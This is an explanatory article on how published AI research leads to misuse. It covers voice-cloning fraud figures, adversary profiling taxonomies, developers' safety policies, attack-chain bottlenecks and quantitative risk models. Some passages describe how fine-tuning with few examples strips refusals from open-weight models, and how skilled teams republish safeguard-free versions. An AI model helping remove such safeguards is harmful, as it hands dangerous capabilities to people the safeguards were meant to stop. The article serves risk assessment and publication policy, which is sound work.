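# From AI research to misuse: tracing paths to harm and deciding what to release

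## How can a published AI result lead to harm?

Misuse of AI research means using something AI researchers have produced to hurt someone on purpose. For example, a scammer who uses speech software to imitate a grandson's voice is misusing research on speech synthesis. Accidents, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist, are a separate subject. Since about 2018, people working on AI, security and policy have tried to work out in advance which results could be misused, who could misuse them, and what those people would still have to do to cause harm once they had a result. This work is meant to help researchers decide what to publish, in how much detail, when and to whom, which is hard to do sensibly without some idea of what might follow.

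A research result is anything a project can release: an idea, a paper, code, data, a trained model, a demonstration or a running service. The adversary is anyone who would misuse it, from a bored teenager to an intelligence agency. The path to harm is the sequence of events that must all happen for the release to lead to injury or loss. If any one of them doesn't happen, nobody gets hurt, however alarming the result looked when it came out.

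### Models, weights and access

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training means running a very large number of examples through the network and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training.

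Many companies keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Customers send requests and receive answers, and the company can refuse a request, look for patterns of abuse or close an account. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the file so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Users usually change it by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples they pick. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a good legal assistant, but it can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Developers have tried to make open models resist this, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples undid the protection. Nobody can recall an open model after release, and nobody monitors what people do with their copies.

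The gap between the two kinds of access also closes quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only several months behind the best closed ones, so a company that offers a capability only through its own service may delay open access to it by less than a year.

Concern about such misuse took roughly its present form in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors that grew out of a 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford. The report counted as malicious any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". At the time, AI researchers shared most of their work online, often with the source code. The report asked whether results in some areas of special concern, such as digital security, should go through a risk assessment before publication,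 as happens in biotechnology and computer security, and whether 2018 was too early for this. It also asked whether access through a provider's service might allow wide use with less misuse, and how long such an arrangement could last once computing power and expertise had spread.

A year later OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, and the field split over whether that was prudent or silly. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, thought the debate needed better information. They recommended threat modelling (writing down who might cause which harm, by what path) for different areas of AI research, with help from experts outside the field. For fake audio and video, these would be people who study disinformation. Outside experts help because a speech researcher knows how good the speech model is but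 probably has no idea how a fraud ring recruits its callers or moves its money, and such steps make up much of the path to harm.

### Three kinds of hazard

In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) loosely adapted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. They distinguished three hazards by what the research puts into the world, and matched each with the adversaries it helps most.

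A product hazard is finished software that someone can use directly for harm. It helps people with very little technical skill, and people with very little motive, who deceive others or break into systems for fun but would not bother if it took a week's work. A data hazard is detailed information or outputs, such as a model, its training data or code. An adversary needs some technical ability to exploit these, but no longer needs first-rate researchers. An attention hazard arises when research, or discussion of research, points people towards an idea. It helps adversaries who had not realised that a new technology could serve their ends.

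Voice cloning can pose all three hazards. A free app that copies voices is a product hazard, the published model behind it is a data hazard, and a newspaper story about a chief executive's cloned voice is an attention hazard. Anyone who builds a simple website around published code turns a data hazard into a product hazard without doing new research. This had already happened with synthetic faces by 2019.

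Measures against one hazard can make another worse. A researcher who worries about giving fraudsters ideas will avoid talking to journalists about cloned voices. But phone companies may need some public alarm before they pay to make caller numbers harder to fake, and that change would reduce the product and data hazards.

### Awareness

Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed three stages between a hazard and an injury: awareness, deployment and sustained use. They applied each stage to voice cloning, in which software takes a recording of a person speaking and produces new speech in the same voice. The software has honest uses in translation and audio editing, but Brundage and colleagues had already seen no obvious reason why its output could not become indistinguishable from a real recording. The technology was still fairly new when Ovadya and Whittlestone published their analysis in 2019, so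 most of the evidence on how criminals use it has appeared since then. This makes voice cloning a decent test of their method.

Awareness means that adversaries know about a capability and believe it would help them. Groups that already do something similar will notice it first, such as the people Ovadya and Whittlestone mention who edit voice clips for political manipulation. Noticing may not be enough, because a scammer who sees the point of voice cloning might still have to persuade a superior that it is worth the cost. Criminal organisations can be slow to change, like other organisations, and a respected third party who vouches for the technology makes the superior easier to persuade.

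This stage no longer holds anyone back. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) lists the cases that persuaded criminals that AI was useful. In 2019 the British subsidiary of an energy company lost $243,000 after a caller who sounded like its German chief executive pressed for an urgent payment. In 2020 a bank manager authorised 17 transfers worth $35 million because of a director's cloned voice and some forged emails. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints from the public about internet crime, now has pages on how fraudsters use AI. It also attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Enterprises of that size have managers and budgets, much as the 2019 analysis supposed.

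### Deployment

An adversary who wants to use a capability still has to get it working. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, five things affect how hard that is.

Misuse of a published result depends first on talent, meaning whether the adversary needs a machine-learning specialist, a programmer, or just somebody who can click a button. It also depends on reproducibility, meaning whether the published papers, code and models are enough to rebuild the capability. For voice cloning, both obstacles have nearly gone. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* reports that under 30 seconds of recorded speech is enough to copy a voice, and commercial services can do the cloning.

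The copies are also good enough to fool people, though the experiments on this need careful reading. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people sixteen short openings of scam calls. Hired speakers had recorded half of them, and a commercial speech service had generated the other half from the same scripts. Listeners classified 37.5 per cent correctly on average. The researchers read this as an inability to tell the two apart, but guessing would give a score near 50 per cent. The lower score suggests that listeners tended to mistake synthetic voices for human ones and human voices for synthetic ones. The experiment used only two voices of each kind, so the result may partly reflect those particular voices. The synthetic voices were also stock voices, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mother would be fooled by a copy of her son's voice. A 2024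 experiment by Barrington and colleagues comes closer to testing that. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) reports that listeners in that experiment recognised an AI voice as artificial about 60 per cent of the time, and mistook a clone for the real person about 80 per cent of the time.

Modifiability concerns how hard safeguards are to get round. In 2019, one company selling voice cloning made its customers read out set phrases, so that they could not easily copy someone else's voice from an old recording. This check works as long as the seller runs the software, but users who download the model and run it on their own machines can remove the check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about general-purpose models, and the same reasoning applies to speech models.

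The fourth factor, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call slottability, is whether the new capability fits into something the adversary already does. Telephone fraudsters had scripts and routines long before AI, and they could add a cloned voice without changing their plans. The last factor is the environment. In the United States in 2019, it was easy to make a call appear to come from a relative's number, which would make a clone of that relative's voice more convincing.

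How easily AI slots into an existing fraud has mattered a great deal, but AI has been most profitable in a different fraud. By 2025, the telephone call used in the 2019 example had also become one channel among several. Losses to scams that begin on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's bulletin *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* adds that text messages were the most common first contact and social media the most costly.

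### Sustained use

Criminals sometimes drop a capability after trying it. Whether it leads to lasting harm depends on its actual return (what it brings in, weighed against the expense and the risk of getting caught) and on the return adversaries perceive. A gang that cannot tell whether cloned voices are helping may stop using them even if they are helping.

The FBI's 2025 figures are the first large-scale data on this stage. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. The shares and averages below come from dividing the FBI totals.

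| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of this type | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Technical support | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
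| Employment | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,700 |

The energy firm's case was business email compromise, in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to pay. Family emergency calls that use a cloned voice in distress fall under confidence fraud. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these calls during the year, about 0.6 per cent of the AI-related total. Investment fraud accounted for about 70 per cent.

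One likely reason is scale. A clone of a grandson's voice can deceive one family, whereas a clone of a celebrity's or well-known executive's voice can be used in an advertisement that thousands of people see. The FBI also describes chat software that lets fraudsters hold thousands of different-looking conversations at once. Much of AI's contribution to investment fraud may therefore be text, with cloned voices playing a minor role.

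It is harder to tell whether AI raises the return on a given fraud. Complaints that mention AI show higher average losses than other complaints for investment and business email fraud, but lower ones for romance and technical support fraud. This mixed pattern is weak evidence, particularly with only 135 business email cases, and the figures don't include what the criminals spent.

The count includes a complaint only if the person filing it mentions AI, as the trade publication PPC Land points out, so it misses every victim who never suspected a synthetic voice. The FBI says the gap between $632 million and the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud overall demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, but it doesn't, because the same gap would appear if most of those frauds had used no AI. The count may also include some frauds that didn't involve AI, since a victim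 of a bogus "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the fraudsters used none.

### What still holds the losses down

With awareness and most of deployment out of the way, the remaining obstacles sit close to the victim and the bank.

Scam targets often do not pay, so a convincing approach does not guarantee a loss. Reported losses to imposter scams, with or without AI, reached $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure (FTC, 2026). But of the roughly one million people who reported such a scam, about four in five had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700 (Quartz, 2026). People who report failed attempts are not a random sample, so the true rate of refusal is unknown.

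Some checks against voice-cloning scams are free. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, describes a participant who knew of older adults receiving fake emergency calls in AI voices. The participant's family then agreed on code words for real emergencies. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, recommends placing a call yourself. Both checks work however good the clone is, because neither requires anyone to tell a real voice from a fake one, but a frightened person has to remember to use them.

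The fraudsters must then move the money out of reach. An FBI team works with financial institutions to freeze stolen transfers, and in 2025 it froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion it tried to stop, or 58 per cent. PPC Land notes that most such interventions have historically concerned business email compromise. Freezing therefore probably works best against frauds like the one on the energy company and less well against those involving cryptocurrency, which account for nearly three-quarters of the losses in complaints mentioning AI.

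### The access ratchet

A capability that has moved along this path seldom moves back. Once it is easy to use and has proved profitable to criminals, it is much harder to deal with than when it was a paper with a demonstration video. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet. They were arguing against a common view among researchers that a capability is unlikely to do harm because nobody has misused it so far. A capability with no record of misuse might be unknown to adversaries, might need a specialist nobody can hire, or might go on sale as an app next month. These cases differ in danger, so the lack of past misuse doesn't show how dangerous a capability is.

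A release is harder to reverse when the model's weights are open. A company that sells voice cloning as a service can later add a consent check or withdraw the service, whereas *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open models come with "no undo button". Ovadya and Whittlestone think delay may still be useful if defenders use the time. Useful defences against voice cloning include code words and return calls, which families and firms could have adopted in 2019 if someone had persuaded them to.

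It can be hard to attribute harm to a single publication. Two pieces of research that look harmless can become dangerous in combination (the composition problem), and a field can advance in steps so small that no single one looks like the place to stop (the slow drip problem). Voice cloning illustrates the composition problem. In the common design, one network captures the characteristics of a voice and another applies them to new words, and neither would worry a reviewer much on its own. Both problems are reasons to trace paths to harm for a whole area of research, as Whittlestone and Ovadya asked, as well as for individual papers.

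### What the 2019 analysis left out

Ovadya and Whittlestone were right about the general pattern. The technology became easy to deploy, criminals used it in existing types of fraud, and they have kept using it. But the example they gave, calls from supposed relatives, was narrower than what followed, and the large losses came through investment schemes, many of which start on social media. The FTC (2025) found that even among older people, the usual targets of the "grandparent" call, investment fraud cost far more than any other type in 2024. Brundage and colleagues had listed voice imitation as a new kind of attack, because most people cannot mimic a voice. The 2025 figures fit better with another of their predictions, that AI would expand existing attacks.

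The three-stage account also doesn't separate the steps between deployment and sustained use. It groups them all under "return on investment", but a fraudster with a working voice clone still has to reach a victim, be believed, get the money sent and keep it. Voice-cloning attempts now fail at these steps, so an assessment that stopped at deployment would describe the technology correctly but misjudge the losses.

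Return on investment is also an awkward measure because some adversaries want something other than money. The FBI describes job applicants who use altered voices in online interviews, apparently to get into a company's computer network. Reported losses are small, about $12.6 million, but the harm that follows from the access may never be recorded as fraud.

The analysis also didn't cover which people have the fewest alternatives. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* pointed out that visual identity checks do not work for blind people, which leaves them with voice verification, possibly the channel most exposed to AI. A population-wide loss figure would barely reflect this difference in options.

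Ovadya and Whittlestone asked whether criminals can measure their own success, but not whether anyone else can. A fraud ring sees how much money comes in each week, but the FBI did not track AI as a separate category in its complaints until 2025, six years after their analysis. The $893 million therefore cannot be compared with any earlier year.

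## What skills and resources would an adversary need?

Voice cloning was profitable for organised fraudsters because they already had callers, scripts and ways of moving money. A teenager with only the software could do little more than play a prank, while an intelligence agency could probably have built the software itself. Assessing whether a technology could be misused therefore requires specifying who would misuse it. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance for developers, similarly states that the risk from AI models depends partly on the motivations, resources and constraints of the people who would misuse them.

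Leaving the adversary vague causes trouble when companies test models before release. Suppose a model completes some harmful task in 2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the adversary can recognise a success, an adversary with the time and money for five attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one with enough for a hundred has about an 87 per cent chance. A company that allowed five attempts might therefore call the model safe while one that allowed a hundred called it dangerous, without either making a mistake. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, uses the choice between 5 and 100 attempts as an example of a decision that depends on the adversary. The paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers should write down which adversary they have in mind before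 testing.

### Six attributes

Zhang describes an adversary by six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing services | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Goes beyond what the field thought possible |
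| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions | Has some expertise, can plan an approach | Works and solves problems alone | Has intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30 people with set roles | 30–100 people under central command | Over 100 people, with institutional memory |
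| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Their own purpose-built facilities | Large, lasting facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1m | $1m–$10m | Over $10m |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Technical sophistication covers only skill with AI models. Prior domain knowledge means expertise in the harmful field, such as biology or hacking, without any help from AI. Zhang separates the two because a model can fill gaps for a beginner but mostly saves time for an expert. The knowledge tiers also account for tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot get from a text. Research on past weapons programmes found that a lack of tacit knowledge held the programmes back. Financial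 capacity covers what a group could buy, as distinct from the infrastructure it already has.

The money tiers come from records of real attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The records on time are less complete, and only 272 of 1,360 cases in a database of American terrorism had usable dates. For computer intrusions, Zhang had to use the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed (a median of 14 days in 2025), which leaves out all their preparation.

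One of Zhang's two completed profiles is a group of five criminals who attack computer systems for money. They are in tier 3 for technical sophistication, infrastructure and finance, and in tier 2 for domain knowledge, organisation and time. Zhang infers that they would mostly want AI to supply knowledge they lack, so a test should check whether the model speeds up their research on targets and lowers the expertise an attack requires. The other profile is a lone researcher with graduate training and hardly any money, who already has the knowledge and would want help with planning. A test that used beginners could therefore miss the danger. A single rating of "moderately capable" would fit both adversaries and hide the difference between them.

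The tiers still leave a lot to judgement, even when Zhang applies them. Zhang calls the criminals' fluency with AI "intermediate" but puts them in the tier above the one with that name. They also rent their infrastructure, although their tier is for groups that own it. Zhang checked the taxonomy against published criteria for a good taxonomy but reports no trial in which several assessors profiled the same group. Such a trial would show whether different people interpret the tiers the same way. The taxonomy also leaves out motive, so a gang that wants money and a group that wants to cause a blackout could have identical profiles but choose different targets and accept different risks.

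### RAND's five levels

The research organisation RAND (2024) took a simpler approach in a study of how to protect model weights from theft. It combined people, money, time and access into a single scale of "operational capacity", on which each level includes the abilities of the levels below. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) used the same definitions to study the theft of research ideas.

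| Level | People | Budget for one operation | Time | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Up to $1m | Several months | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, insiders |
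| 4 | 100, from several professions | Up to $10m | A year | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1bn | Years | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND's scale is quicker to use than Zhang's and extends further at the top. Zhang's highest tiers begin at $10 million, 100 people and six months, so they barely distinguish between RAND's two state levels, whose budgets differ a hundredfold. The gap between states and everyone else is larger than the budgets suggest, since a state can also use infrastructure it built over decades. According to RAND's definitions, the leading states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year.

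However, a single scale has no natural place for an adversary who is strong in one respect and weak in another. RAND puts disgruntled employees on level 3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though an employee has far less money and far more access. This grouping makes sense for a company planning its security, but it is less useful to a researcher deciding whether to publish.

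Even an adversary at a low level can do harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which ways of stealing ideas were feasible at each level, and the experts judged several feasible even for amateurs, mainly because they exploit the defender's mistakes. The skills and resources an adversary needs therefore depend partly on how careful the target is.

### Adversaries in company policies

Many leading AI developers have published safety policies, which set out the model capabilities that would trigger extra precautions. Zhang went through the twelve that were public on 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of an adversary.

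| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Computer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | A "moderately skilled actor" with undergraduate-level knowledge of such attacks |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, up to well-resourced teams | None |
| Cohere | None | None |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology; "a determined actor" | "A determined actor" |
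| Google DeepMind | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Well-resourced state actors |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | An expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1m of computing |
| Meta | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors, in small cells or well-resourced groups | Only the time human expert teams would need |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled actor; an expert with a PhD-level education | Low- and low-to-medium-skilled actors; a well-resourced expert |
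| NAVER | None | None |
| Nvidia | None | None |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background, experts, non-state actors, terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
| xAI | None | None |

Four of the twelve companies describe no adversary at all. Anthropic describes none for computer attacks, and Meta gives a measure of how hard the work is without saying who would do it. On a strict count, half of the twelve policies describe no adversary for computer attacks.

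The labels also mean different things in different policies. Someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering has a "basic" technical background according to Anthropic but could count as "medium-skilled" at Microsoft. Amazon's "moderately skilled" attacker has studied hacking to undergraduate level, which most science graduates have not. Two companies could each report that their model gave moderately skilled people little help and mean quite different people, which Zhang describes as measuring each change from "a different zero".

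Magic gives the most complete description, specifying the adversary's education, time and money. But the undergraduate it describes doesn't fit any single level of RAND's scale, because one person working alone belongs on level 1 or 2 and a $1 million budget belongs on level 3.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of AI developers, notes that several companies say they will act if a model gives attackers "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, but have no shared definition of these words. It also reports that companies' policies concentrate on attackers with little skill and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups. Such groups may gain less from AI at first, but they could do great harm.

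Zhang also notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly not said publicly which adversaries they worry about, even though their releases are permanent.

Testing would still be difficult with better descriptions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a company may be unable to match an adversary's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and that imitating an adversary realistically might itself be dangerous or unethical.

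### The Goldilocks zone

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication most helps adversaries who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The benefit to an adversary is roughly the chance that they could use the result once it was public, minus the chance that they would have obtained it anyway. Both chances are close to zero for people with very little skill, and both may be close to one for the best state laboratories. The difference is largest somewhere in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone.

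The zone's position depends on the result. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publication helps even very capable adversaries, and the zone stretches upwards. If a result takes almost no skill to use, the zone stretches down to "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who run other people's programs.

A single publication can also have several zones, because its parts help different people. The scientific idea matters most to strong groups that would not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, since strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to those who cannot afford to train the model. Withholding the code and weights while publishing the paper therefore hinders weak or poor adversaries but does little to slow strong ones. This protection tends to wear off as others build easier tools from the paper.

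Shevlane and Dafoe arrived at the zone by reasoning, without data on how many adversaries there are at each level of skill. Those numbers matter because a small benefit to thousands of adversaries could cause more total harm than a large benefit to three. For computer attacks, the Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to weigh help to many novices against help that lets one group mount a very large attack.

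### When skilled groups supply everyone else

The adversaries discussed so far each work alone. Concordia AI and Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers what happens when adversaries pass things on to others. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI is a Chinese company that develops open-weight models.

One classification has four types of actor. Ordinary users run a model without modifying it and rely on other people's methods of bypassing its safeguards. Skilled developers can modify a model with public tools and a single machine. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

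Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that the interaction between these types matters more than any one of them. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then download without knowing how the team did it. In Zhang's terms, a tier 1 user benefits from tier 4 work. The team need not intend harm, since some members may simply dislike models that refuse requests. An assessment that considers only what an unskilled person could do alone will therefore underestimate the danger. Assessors need to consider what the most capable group willing to share its work could do, which a profile of a single adversary leaves out.

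Concordia AI and Z.AI say that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now restricts the work to well-resourced actors. Most ordinary users could not run such a model at home even after someone had altered it for them, though they could run a smaller one. Somebody would have to host the large model, and a public host is probably easier to find and shut down than thousands of private copies.

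### What AI agents do to a fixed profile

All these schemes treat skill as something people have, but AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, may supply the skill themselves. The Frontier Model Forum points out that human operators' expertise and free time limit AI-assisted attacks, whereas a fully autonomous system could work continuously on many targets at once.

Agents are a bigger problem for some of Zhang's attributes than for others. Prior domain knowledge is by definition what a person knows without AI, so an agent doesn't make that entry wrong, but the entry becomes a poorer guide to what the person can do. The problem is greater for technical sophistication, because if an agent can retrain a model on request, somebody who can only type prompts can get a tier 4 result. Zhang also writes that no individual, however skilled, can divide up labour or run parallel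 projects as a large organisation does, but one person directing a team of agents might manage both.

The money tiers have a similar problem. Zhang's lowest tier, under $1,000, already covers subscriptions to leading models, which cost $20 to $100 a month in April 2026. As the models improve, the same small budget buys more skill. Zhang partly allows for this by including separate tiers for operations that take less than a day or less than a week, because AI may shorten attacks. Zhang also cites British government research in which larger computing budgets raised AI success rates on hacking tasks.

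RAND's scale holds up better because it defines an operation by the human work it is equivalent to. One person whose agents do the work of ten experienced professionals for several months would count as level 3. However, the list of typical actors for each level would go out of date, as would any estimate of how many people can reach that level.

It is less clear how far agents already replace human skill. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents at several stages of computer attacks. These groups presumably already had skilled hackers, so the cases don't show that a novice could do the same. They suggest that company policies pay too little attention to experts. Zhang cites a 2026 trial in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as beginners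 with only a search engine, but accurate answers don't show that a beginner could carry out a plan.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends revising assumptions about adversaries regularly, as new incidents and test results come in. Zhang proposes outside audits whenever a company changes its policy or releases a leading model. Those audits would usefully check that the company had tested against the adversary it described, but not whether that adversary was still realistic. Keeping an adversary profile realistic is harder for open-weight models, because the weights stay in circulation while the agents and tools around them improve. A profile for such a release would have to describe adversaries as they will be in a few years.

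AI agents are less help with physical tasks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that serious harm often requires equipment, a means of distribution or complicated physical work, and that controls on dangerous materials may affect the risk more than the model does. Lack of a laboratory should therefore remain an obstacle for longer than lack of programming skill.

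## How is AI's contribution to each step of an attack measured?

An adversary without a laboratory may fail even if AI makes every other part of the plan easy. To find such obstacles, assessors divide an attack into an attack chain, the series of steps that must all succeed, and ask how much AI helps with each one. The step that most limits the attack is called the bottleneck.

Suppose an attack has four steps, and the adversary's chances of completing each one, if the earlier steps have worked, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives a 7.3 per cent chance that the attack succeeds. An AI system that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to 8.1 per cent, while one that raised the hard step from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise it to 21.9 per cent. Even perfect help with all three easy steps would raise it only to 10 per cent. A company that tested a model only on the easy steps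 would therefore learn very little about the danger, even if the model performed them perfectly.

AI can also ease a bottleneck by opening a second way past it. If the adversary can try two independent methods for the hard step, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent, and the whole attack succeeds 13.9 per cent of the time. But if a failed first try exposes the adversary, the second method is useless and the attack's chance of success stays at 7.3 per cent.

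### Google DeepMind's cost method

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for the stages that make attacks expensive. They argued that AI's main danger in computer security is that it could make these stages cheap, which would put attacks that once took a well-funded group within reach of many more people. To track this, they proposed following the price of a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians track inflation by following the price of a basket of goods.

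The researchers chose seven types of attack that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. These range from deceptive emails to intrusions through software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. To see where attackers wanted help, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. People had asked AI to research targets, help with programming, make fraudulent messages more persuasive and pick out sensitive documents from large collections. Some of this evidence came from known hacking groups' use of Google's Gemini models. It shows what those groups asked for, but not whether the answers helped, and it excludes any group that Google had not identified.

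To estimate costs, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten Google security experts to assess thirteen famous attacks from 2010 onwards. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take to repeat without AI. The imagined attacker was a Google security expert of average skill. The experts then reviewed each other's figures. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted any phase that made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost as a bottleneck.

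| Phase of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Preparing tools | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivering them | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installing a foothold | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Carrying out the aim | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

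A single espionage campaign accounts for most of the last figure. Without it, the average cost of carrying out the aim falls to $16,500.

All thirteen attacks in the survey were chosen for their high impact, so the results show where successful attackers spent their money but reveal little about where unsuccessful ones got stuck. Surveying more experts would not fix this. Cost is also an imperfect sign of difficulty. A step that takes one day but fails nine times in ten would add little to the cost of an attack, though it might stop most attackers. A beginner could also get stuck at a phase that costs a Google expert almost nothing.

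Rodriguez and colleagues then tested a model on the skills the bottlenecks require. They used 50 hacking challenges that the firm Pattern Labs had kept private, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It did best on challenges that involved avoiding detection, solving 40 per cent, and worst on those that involved exploiting software flaws, solving about 6 per cent. They concluded that AI at that time mostly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale. They also noticed that most existing tests focused on exploiting flaws and neglected the skill of avoiding detection, where the model had done best.

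The framework also calls for measures of the time saved, the expertise an attacker still needs and how easily the model can repeat a task on many targets. An assessor would need all of these, along with the success rate, to say how much easier an attack had become.

### SaferAI's formula

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al.), which uses probabilities where DeepMind used costs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues prefer probabilities because they are easy to combine and apply to any kind of harm, whereas measuring cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. They also think the two approaches complement each other.

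The method has six steps. Assessors choose scenarios, break each one into factors they can estimate, and estimate those factors for a world without AI. They then pick indicators of what a model can do, estimate how each factor changes as the indicator rises, and combine everything into a figure for yearly damage. The central formula is:

Expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

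The chance of success comes from an attack chain like the one above. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt that four-step attack five times a year, and each success costs the victim $100,000. Suppose AI then raises the chance of completing the hard step from 0.1 to 0.3, attracts some new groups, speeds up the work and helps the criminals choose richer victims.

| Factor (invented numbers) | Before AI | With AI | Increase |
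|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 300 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 times |
| Chance of success | 7.3% | 21.9% | 3 times |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.2 times |
| Expected damage per year | $7.3m | $47.2m | 6.5 times |

No single factor more than triples, but the damage rises to 6.5 times its original level. An assessor who measured only the chance of success would miss more than half of that increase. SaferAI also calculates each factor's contribution on a logarithmic scale, because the factors multiply. In this example, the chance of success accounts for about 59 per cent of the rise on that scale, the extra actors for 22 per cent, and the other two factors for just under 10 per cent each.

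Nobody can look up how much a model helps with a given step, so Murray and colleagues estimate it using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, and to estimate each factor for attackers who have full use of that model. The answers form a scale that can be used to convert a new model's benchmark score into an estimate of damage without another survey.

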